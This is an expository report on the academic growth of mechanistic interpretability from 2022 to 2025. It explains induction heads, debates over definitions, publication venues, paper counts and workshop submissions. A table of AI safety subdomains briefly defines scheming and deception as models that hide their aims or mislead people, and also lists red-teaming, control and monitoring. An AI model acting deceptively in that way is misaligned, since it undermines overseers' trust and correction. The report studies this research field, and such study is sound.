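# The growth of mechanistic interpretability in universities, 2022 to 2025

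## What mechanistic interpretability is and where it was published before 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights. It adjusts them, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Reading through the weights of a finished network reveals almost nothing about how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), written at the AI company Anthropic, compares the task to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

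In 2022 most work called mechanistic interpretability came from Anthropic, a few non-profit organisations and internet forums. By 2025 the subject had its own workshops at the largest machine learning conferences, and many universities had groups working on it. Many of the people who started it cared about AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. This history raises the questions of how far universities took up the subject and whether it gave PhD students and faculty a way to work on AI safety without risking their careers.

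### A worked example: the induction head

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates the list. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information from one token to another. At each position *i*, a head assigns a share of attention to that position and every earlier one, and the shares add up to 1. Simplifying the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the head's output at position *i* is

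output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · M · x(j)

where x(j) is the list of activations at position *j*, A(i, j) is the share of attention that *j* receives, and M is a fixed matrix built from the head's weights. The formula separates two jobs. A settles which tokens the head takes information from, and M settles what information it carries over.

Suppose the input is "ABABA", with each letter a token. A trained model will tend to continue with "B", and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use this case to illustrate what a mechanistic explanation looks like. Two heads in different layers produce the answer:

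1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. Both positions that hold B now also carry a record that an A came before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head proper, operates at the final A. It puts most of its attention on positions whose record matches the current token, which means the positions that followed an earlier A. Both of them hold B.
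3. The same head copies the identity of that token forward, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it can work on sequences unlike anything in the training data. The later head uses the earlier head's output, so the two must be in different layers. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

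In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads account for most "in-context learning" in realistic models, meaning the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They measured this as the average prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th. Tracing the circuit through the weights of a large model was too complicated, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and its output makes that token more likely to be predicted next. They studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, in-context learning dropped sharply when the induction heads were switched off. For large models, their evidence was mostly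 correlational, and they rated it as medium support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

Switching off a head is an intervention, meaning that the researcher changes activations during a run and observes the effect on the output. Observation alone can show that a head is active whenever the model repeats a pattern, but testing whether the repetition depends on the head takes an intervention. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. To check whether breaking any part of the network would have the same effect, the experiment also zeroed an equal number of randomly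 chosen other heads, which did little or no damage.

A company described induction heads on its own website in 2021, and researchers have since asked why they form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

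### Four meanings of one label

People use "mechanistic interpretability" for several different things. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four meanings:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking input to output by way of the activations in between.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not.
- Narrow cultural: any research that comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community.
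- Broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

The induction head paper fits all four meanings of the term, but plenty of other work does not. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that they trained a small classifier to read this information from the model's internal states, then used the classifier's mistakes to correct those states, which improved the model's predictions. The study fits both technical meanings because it intervened on activations. It does not fit the narrow cultural meaning, because its authors belonged to an older academic community and wrote two years before the label first appeared in public.

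ROME, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing what a language model has stored, is harder to classify. It relies on activation patching, in which the researcher records activations from one run and inserts them into another. In a popular guide to the field that year, Neel Nanda, an author of both Anthropic papers above, credited activation patching to ROME and classed the technique as mechanistic, but not ROME itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that other researchers had used the technique on neural networks in 2020. Tests that only compare a model's inputs with its outputs don't examine its internals, and count as mechanistic only if the term covers all of interpretability.

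Researchers have tried to tighten the definition but have not agreed on one. Some want a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, an induction head is only part of an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and by its AI safety motivation, though a reader could not identify that motivation from the researchers' methods.

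The choice of meaning affects how growth is measured. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand, which is close to the technical meanings. They also observe that many researchers who do such work may not know the name. A search for the phrase therefore finds people who have adopted the name, and their number can rise faster than the amount of research.

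### How machine learning papers get published

Unlike most scientists, computer scientists give more weight to conference papers than to journal articles. A machine learning paper can appear in three main ways.

The quickest way to publish is as a preprint, which authors put online themselves, usually on the server arXiv, without peer review. The next quickest is at a workshop, a specialist meeting of about a day attached to a larger conference. Workshop organisers review submissions fairly lightly and often publish no formal proceedings, so authors can later publish an improved version elsewhere. Some workshops on language do publish proceedings.

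The main track of a conference is much more demanding. ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is typical. Under the timetable in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), authors submitted papers by 9 December and reviewers read them for three weeks in January and February. Authors then replied to the reviews, the reviewers discussed the papers, two levels of area chairs made recommendations, and the programme chairs announced decisions on 3 April. ACL 2020 accepted 779 of 3,429 submissions, or 22.7%, according to its *General Conference Statistics* (2020). Leading conferences, including the three big general ones in machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), normally accept roughly 20 to 30% of submissions.

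Main-track papers help PhD students get academic jobs. People who hire postdocs and faculty seldom have time to judge specialist work, so they look at whether a candidate's papers passed tough review. A rejection can set a student back half a year in a degree that lasts perhaps five. Students therefore take a real risk if they pick a subject that main-track reviewers do not recognise, or one whose results appear mostly as blog posts.

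How much the venue matters probably depends on the department. The closest thing to testimony comes from *Distill*, an online journal that tried for several years to win academic credit for interactive articles and other unconventional work before its editors gave up on the idea. In Distill (2021) they wrote that more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while more conservative ones "remain unmoved" even when a journal had published them. This is their impression, not hiring data, but it carries some weight because they had a strong interest in the opposite being true.

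### Two communities with different habits

Academics were studying the insides of language models well before anyone called it mechanistic. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language, published focused analyses of neural models from about 2016. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveyed this work, much of it on which linguistic concepts a network captures. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in October 2018 at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. The organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up.

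A favourite method at the workshop was probing, which involves training a simple classifier on a model's activations to see whether it can recover information such as each word's part of speech. Participants were already finding weaknesses in the method. Zhang and Bowman showed that probes scored quite well even on networks with random, untrained weights. A successful probe might therefore have learned the task itself, using little from the model except which words were nearby. Mechanistic researchers later ran into versions of the same problem.

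In 2020, ACL added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", one of four new tracks that year. Its chairs said that understanding the behaviour of the best models had become critical. Two of the three BlackboxNLP organisers, Alishahi and Chrupała, served as area chairs for the track, as did Belinkov, so people who knew the subject could now recommend papers on it for the main programme.

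By 2020 interpretability had a regular track at ACL, a top conference, but the acceptance figures don't show whether interpretability papers were easier to publish there than papers on other subjects. In the final statistics for that year, the track accepted 29 of 95 papers, or 30.5%. The rate for the whole conference was 25.2%, leaving out withdrawn and disqualified papers as the track totals do. At that rate the track would have accepted about five fewer papers. But ACL had listed 164 submissions in the track earlier in the year, and 29 out of 164 would be under 18%. Withdrawals account for some of the difference between the two totals, and transfers to other tracks probably account for much of the rest.

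The mechanistic interpretability community started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a vision model neuron by neuron. It described "features", meaningful properties that the activations represent, and "circuits", groups of features together with the weights that connect them. One family of neurons responded to curves at different angles. The team traced how the network built these curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, and could imitate them fairly closely by setting weights by hand. Other neurons were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no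 theme common to all three.

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran on *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. The format deliberately departed from academic custom, since a single circuit was, as *Distill* acknowledged, a small and unusual topic for a normal machine learning paper. Contributors organised the thread in a channel that anyone could join on Slack, a group messaging service. The existing authors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed. Articles in the thread did not go through anything resembling the ACL timetable.

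The journal *Distill* went on hiatus in July 2021, partly because its volunteer editors had burned out. By then, several of the Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they would previously have submitted their work to *Distill*. With the journal on hiatus, they built a website for it instead. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" appeared there in December 2021 and "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" in March 2022.

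Many members of the community that grew up around this work came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models might pose an existential risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, members shared most of their research on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Members rarely posted preprints or submitted to academic venues, and some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from NLP and write with some irritation, though they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda as well as with Belinkov.

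Because the two communities were separate, many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 and rediscovered older methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that research databases do not list the blog and forum posts, so a count based on those databases starts too low. Part of any later rise in that count will be existing activity moving to publications that the databases do list.

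In 2022, a PhD student who wanted to study the insides of language models could publish at BlackboxNLP and in the ACL track, both established academic venues. The group doing this work for the sake of AI safety held most of its discussions on forums and in chat channels. When its members began sending papers to academic conferences, few went to the NLP venues. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit there, and BlackboxNLP put mechanistic researchers on a panel in 2023, but they mostly preferred general machine learning conferences, partly because of ACL's rules on preprints at the time. They also set up their own workshops.

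## Counts of papers at conferences and in databases

Academic venues published more papers on mechanistic interpretability after 2022, as would be expected if the field moved from forums into universities, but it is hard to say how many. For 2024 alone, the counts range from 23 papers to 257. Some are keyword counts, which include papers with a chosen term in the title, keywords or abstract. Others are classifier counts, which use a language model to categorize papers by title and abstract. The counts also cover different conferences and databases, and some include interpretability research that few people would call mechanistic.

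### The position in 2021

The most useful baseline comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET maintains a map of the world's scientific literature that groups papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. Toner and Acharya searched the map for clusters on three safety subjects: interpretability, robustness (keeping AI systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want, rather than giving it a fixed goal).

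The researchers searched clusters of papers linked by citations for keywords such as "interpretability" and "explainability". In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. The researchers narrowed these to 13 by reading 20 to 30 titles from each, then to eight by checking random samples of papers. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Because the clusters are based on citations, they can include papers that use none of the keywords.

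Robustness was the largest of the three subjects, with 6,154 papers, followed by interpretability with 5,004 and reward learning with 4,039. The clusters included some papers on other subjects. Toner and Acharya's relevance estimates for each cluster imply that about 5,600 papers were actually on robustness and 4,200 on interpretability.

One cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In one well-known case, tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus led a classifier to label it an ostrich. The robustness clusters contained almost no research before 2014 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Academics therefore took up one safety-related subject very quickly, a few years before the growth of mechanistic interpretability.

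The label "mechanistic interpretability" had been public for only about a year, so almost all the interpretability research in the CSET map must have gone by other names. The larger of the two clusters covered many techniques for making models easier to understand, and the smaller covered extracting decision rules from neural networks. The most cited paper, by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, introduced a way to visualise what the layers of an image network respond to.

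The baseline also leaves out much of the NLP research. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 548 papers that included work on how networks represent language, the focus of the BlackboxNLP workshop. They excluded it because they judged only about 16% of it relevant, an estimate they called especially tentative. A much wider search in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a study of trends in NLP interpretability, gives some idea of what lay outside the chosen clusters. Its queries on the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, such as "NLP interpretability", returned 14,676 papers. That count includes irrelevant results the study later filtered out, so it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

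### Papers that carry the name

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) traces how topics rise and fall in AI, using 80,814 papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Software chose the phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords that were closest in meaning to the paper as a whole. It then merged variants of the same phrase into one label.

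The label "mechanistic interpretability" was applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers came from three of the five conferences.

These figures probably greatly undercount research on the subject. A paper on induction heads could easily be missed if its keywords were "circuits" and "in-context learning". Khanbayov and Kurban's counts for larger topics also depend heavily on the choice of label. In 2025, about 1,296 papers had the label "large language models", but 3,720 had some keyword containing "language model". Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had about 595 papers under its main label and 1,202 when related labels were included.

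Preprint counts are higher. A search of arXiv titles and abstracts for the terms "mechanistic interpretability", "probing" and "sparse autoencoders" returns 81 papers for 2022, 125 for 2023, 257 for 2024 and 657 for 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will be easier to interpret. An earlier version of the search also included the word "interpretability" on its own. Removing it cut the count several-fold, because it matched so many general machine learning papers.

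Web of Science, a subscription database of journals and some conference proceedings, gives counts at the low end. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched it for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They judged the results accurate but sparse. They had the opposite problem in PubMed, a database of medical research, where most of the results had nothing to do with the insides of neural networks. One, for example, combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. Biologists and doctors have long used "mechanistic" for explanations of how a disease or a drug works.

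### Papers sorted by subject

A classifier can count a paper regardless of what its authors call their work. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed explainability research, which covers all attempts to explain what AI models do. They searched abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 for words such as "interpretability" and "explainable". A language model then selected 617 papers as mainly about explaining machine learning models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

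The model used by Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 19% of the papers, or about 117, as mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword method found 40 for the same two years, even though it covered two more conferences. So at least in 2023 and 2024, the keyword count seems to have missed about two thirds of the papers that a reader would recognise as mechanistic interpretability. The comparison is rough, because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That error rate could shift the 19% noticeably.

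The largest classifier count is the AI Safety Research Tracker, which *How much of ML research is about AI safety* introduced in 2026. Its creators had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from systems that pursue the wrong goals
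- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper. The creators published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions.

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

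| Year | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences' acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30% over this period, so they did not become easier to get into. The share of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Some of that increase may come from how authors describe their work, because a model given only titles and abstracts will count more safety papers if more abstracts mention safety, even if the research has not changed.

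Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. (The arXiv search happens to give the same number for 2025 alone, but the two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

| Subdomain | Papers | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | explaining what goes on inside models |
| Alignment training | 457 | training models to act as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | resisting inputs designed to make a model fail |
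| Red-teaming | 286 | attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | filters and refusals that block harmful uses |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | testing for abilities that could cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | watching models in use for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | risks from AI systems that interact |
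| Scheming and deception | 34 | models that hide their aims or mislead people |
| Agent foundations | 27 | mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | limiting the harm an untrusted model could do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | predicting AI progress and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them |
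| Biorisk | 3 | AI assistance with biological weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | whether AI systems have interests that matter morally |

At least 495 of the 657 interpretability papers, or three quarters, date from 2024 or later. This minimum assumes that interpretability was the subject of every safety paper from 2019 and 2023 and half of the 105 from 2020 to 2022. It can't have been the subject of more than half in those three years, because adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain. The 495 papers are about 1.5% of everything the three conferences accepted from 2024 on.

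In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the leading subject in the tracker's count of research on the risks of advanced AI. The CSET map is consistent with this, since robustness was still ahead in the data from 2021. But the tracker's 298 papers on adversarial robustness are a small part of the research on that subject. CSET had found more than 4,000 papers in one cluster on adversarial examples, though it drew on a far wider literature than three conferences. A paper on fooling an ordinary image classifier would probably go into the tracker's reliability class, outside safety. The tracker's figures therefore do not show that more people at these conferences worked on interpretability than on adversarial robustness as a whole.

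*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including ACL and three on AI ethics. Its percentages imply that the number of interpretability papers classed as safety rose from about 20 in 2020 to about 420 in 2025.

### Growth relative to other research

Nearly every subject in AI gained papers in these years because the conferences themselves grew so quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences accepted 12,121 papers in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025. Over the same period the number of papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" rose from 13 to 100. Dividing one increase by the other gives the growth in the subject's share of all papers:

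(100 ÷ 13) ÷ (19,800 ÷ 12,121) ≈ 7.7 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 4.7

The share went from 0.11% to 0.51%, with most of the increase in 2025. It was 0.19% in 2024.

Khanbayov and Kurban describe the papers in these totals as main-track, but they list 1,263 ACL papers for 2020, while ACL's own statistics show 779 acceptances and Silva lists 778. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban list 4,547 ACL papers and Silva lists 1,698. The larger figures must include papers from outside the main track. Using Silva's ACL figures in the totals makes little difference to the growth rate, as the share still rises about 4.6-fold.

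The small starting number matters more, because it makes the exact figure of 7.7 unreliable. If the software had found five more papers in 2023, the increase would have been 5.6-fold, and with five fewer it would have been 12.5-fold.

Much of the research on mechanistic interpretability is about language models, so it could have grown only because research on language models did. Khanbayov and Kurban found 944 papers with a language-model keyword in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, a 3.9-fold rise. For every hundred of these papers, there were 1.4 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and 2.7 in 2025. The growth in language-model research can therefore explain much of the growth in mechanistic interpretability but not all of it, at least among papers that use the name. The timing also affects the comparison, because language-model papers had already risen steeply between 2022 and 2023, before these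 conferences had many papers on mechanistic interpretability.

In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 934 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2022 and 1,963 in 2024, a little more than double. Publications on mechanistic interpretability rose from 3 to 23 over the same period, but in 2024 there was still only about one for every 85 on explainable AI.

Set against other safety research, though, the growth looks much less unusual. A separate arXiv search for AI safety papers of all kinds, which counts each paper once, finds 427 in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025. This is an 8.9-fold rise, slightly more than the 8.1-fold rise in the interpretability search. The ratio between the two went down and then partly recovered:

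| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| All safety papers | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Ratio | 19% | 14% | 12% | 17% |

The two searches use different terms, so the safety papers may not include all the interpretability papers, and the ratio is not exactly a share. Silva's figures also suggest that interpretability grew no faster than the rest of safety research. In those figures, its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, as other safety subjects grew from almost nothing.

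Hundreds of papers also appeared on alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards, which suggests that interpretability was not the only kind of safety work that top conferences would accept. Interpretability stands out more for its size, and for having been comparatively large early on, than for its speed of growth.

The growth continued into 2026, at least for safety research in general. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers that year, more than all three conferences together in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027 at the five conferences they studied. Their forecast starts from a set of early-warning signs, such as rapid growth across several conferences at once. When they applied the same signs to data up to 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics flagged went on to triple by 2025, twice the success rate of picking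 topics at random.

### Why the counts differ

The counts put side by side show how far apart they are:

| Count | Where | Method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | keyword | 3 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | keyword | 13 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 100 in 2025 |
| arXiv search | arXiv preprints | keyword, several terms | 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024, 657 in 2025 |
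| Moshkovitz and colleagues | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | classifier, mechanistic interpretability | about 117 in 2023 and 2024 together |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | classifier, interpretability within safety | 657 from 2019 to 2026 |
| Silva | ten conferences | classifier, interpretability within safety | about 20 in 2020, about 420 in 2025 |

The counts differ partly because they draw on different sources. ArXiv includes papers that conferences rejected or never received. Main-track counts leave out workshops, where new subjects often appear first. Even counts of the same conferences differ widely, because they use different criteria for which papers belong to the subject.

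Every keyword count is too low because it misses authors who do not use the name, a problem that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call "exclusion". The size of the undercount depends on how broadly one defines the field. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the inner workings of models, organises about 13,000 studies, including some blog posts, under a broad scheme of mechanistic interpretability. It needed its own scheme partly because researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms. A search for any single phrase would find only a small part of such a collection.

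Excluding papers that don't use the name also distorts growth, because the count rises as researchers adopt the name for work they would have done anyway. Probing, an older NLP method, is the clearest example, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that people now often class it as mechanistic. The arXiv search includes probing as a search term, so it counts some research from the older tradition. This makes its total harder to interpret but should make its growth less sensitive to relabelling. From 2023 to 2025 it did grow more slowly than the conference keyword count, 5.3-fold against 7.7-fold.

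Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the growth, because the older names did not decline. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the plain label "interpretability" peaked between 2023 and 2025 at 4.4 times its 2022 level. If researchers had mainly been swapping names, the older label should have stalled as the new one spread. Some researchers surely did switch, and growth in the whole field may hide the switching.

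Classifier counts avoid the problem of names but have to separate interpretability that counts as safety from interpretability that does not. The tracker's model can put a paper in only one class, and explainable AI belongs to a class outside safety. A study of the circuits in a small language model could reasonably be put in either class. For 2023 and 2024, the tracker has 471 safety papers on all subjects, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 explainability papers at the same conferences. Even if all 471 were about interpretability, the tracker must have left at least 146 explainability papers out of its safety class.

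The actual number left over was probably much higher. If interpretability made up 28% of safety papers in 2023 and 2024, as it did over the whole period, the tracker would have about 130 interpretability papers for those two years. That is close to the 117 that Moshkovitz and colleagues classed as mechanistic, though the two groups may not contain the same papers. The tracker's creators acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and slightly different instructions to the model could move many papers across it.

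## Submissions to specialist workshops

Main-track counts include only accepted papers. Workshop submissions give an earlier view of how many people were trying to publish on mechanistic interpretability. The best record comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. Interest clearly grew, but submitting a paper also became easier in those two years because the workshop relaxed its rules and AI tools became able to write much of a paper.

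### Three editions in two years

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The organisers wrote that they wanted to bring together people in industry and academia, who were working on the subject fairly separately and with slightly different notation and terms (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024). Five of the seven organisers worked or studied at universities: two at Berkeley and one each at Oxford, Tel Aviv and MIT. Chris Olah gave a talk by video link. Naomi Saphra, whose history of the two interpretability communities came out the same year, sat on the panel. One prize-winning paper tested the hypothesis that language models contain circuits, and another discussed the problems with using counterfactuals to interpret networks.

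Neel Nanda, one of the organisers, called this first edition a lagging indicator that the subject was gaining legitimacy as an academic field. A lagging indicator changes only after the thing it measures, which fits how conferences choose workshops. Neu and Paquette (2026), the workshop chairs for ICML 2026, write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they turned down proposals that lacked a nearly complete list of confirmed speakers, a well-designed organising committee or a clear case for the topic's relevance. A subject can meet those conditions only if it already has enough established researchers to speak, organise and review.

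In 2026, ICML received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44 of them, or 18%. The two chairs, Neu and Paquette, chose without outside reviewers. They thought that about 70 proposals would have made great workshops, and they acknowledge that their personal taste as scientists influenced the final cuts. Mechanistic interpretability won a place, which shows that two senior scientists thought it deserved one, but this is weaker evidence of what the thousands of main-track reviewers think of the field.

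The workshop's submissions more than doubled from each edition to the next:

| Edition | Announced deadline | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Vienna | 29 May 2024 | 143 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 8 May 2026 | 801 |

The gaps between the deadlines are unequal, so the table understates how much the growth sped up. Submissions grew at a rate that would double them about every 13 months between the first two deadlines, and about every six and a half months between the second and third. Two more doublings would bring the workshop to roughly 3,200 submissions, close to what ICLR received in 2022.

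The workshop was still much smaller than the conference that hosted it. ICML's main track received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), or about 30 times as many as the workshop.

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, reports that more than 600 people attended the NeurIPS 2025 edition. Alishahi and colleagues had more than 600 sign-ups for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018. The comparison is loose because not everyone who signs up attends, but it suggests that a large audience for research on the insides of language models existed well before the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread. The difference in submissions was much larger, with 75 at BlackboxNLP in 2018 and 320 at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

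### What it cost to submit

A workshop paper takes less work and carries less risk for its author than a main-track paper. The first edition took submissions of four or eight pages. It was non-archival, so authors could still publish the same work elsewhere. Authors heard back 25 days after the deadline, compared with nearly four months at ACL 2020. Reviewers accepted 93 of the 143 submissions, or 65%, about two to three times the usual rate at a leading conference.

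The organisers also expected submissions from people outside universities. They warned that anyone without an institutional email address might wait up to two weeks for an account on OpenReview, the website that handled submissions.

Later editions were open to more papers. In 2024 the organisers accepted work that was under review elsewhere but refused anything that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. For NeurIPS 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers under review for the main conference and promised an "expansive view" of what could advance the field. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) also invited papers that the ICML main track had already accepted. Authors could resubmit these papers with almost no extra work, which would raise the workshop's total without adding any research. Some of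 the jump from 320 to 801 submissions may therefore come from the new rule.

Some of the growth also came from single-author papers, which rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to about 190 in 2026 (24%). A solo author does not need a supervisor or collaborator to agree that a paper is ready. Solo papers account for only a little over a quarter of the total increase, as papers with two or more authors also grew 4.7-fold, from about 130 to about 610.

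The share of papers whose first author had submitted more than one to the same edition rose too, from about 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six papers in 2026. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many different people were submitting as first authors:

- In 2026, 19% of 801 is about 152 papers by repeat first authors. The other 649 papers each had a different first author.
- Each repeat author had at least two papers, so there were at most 76 of them. If none had more than six, there were at least 26.
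- That makes between 675 and 725 first authors in 2026. The same calculation for 2024 gives just under 140.

The number of first authors therefore grew about fivefold, nearly as fast as the number of submissions, so prolific individuals cannot explain most of the rise in submissions. The field did not necessarily have five times as many researchers, because some of the 2026 authors had probably worked on the subject for years and published elsewhere, and others may have tried it for a few weeks with an AI agent and moved on.

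### Submissions written by AI

By 2026, anyone could have a coding agent run experiments on a research question and produce something that looked like a conference paper. The workshop's programme chairs read hundreds of abstracts between them that year, and often couldn't understand what an abstract claimed even after reading it three times. Reviewers complained about the time they spent on low-effort papers.

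To measure the problem, the chairs ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Their software split the text of each paper into chunks, and Pangram scored each chunk. The chairs flagged chunks that scored above 0.75 and rated each paper by the percentage of its chunks flagged. They took the detector and thresholds from an earlier NeurIPS analysis of position papers, so they did not tune the method to their own workshop.

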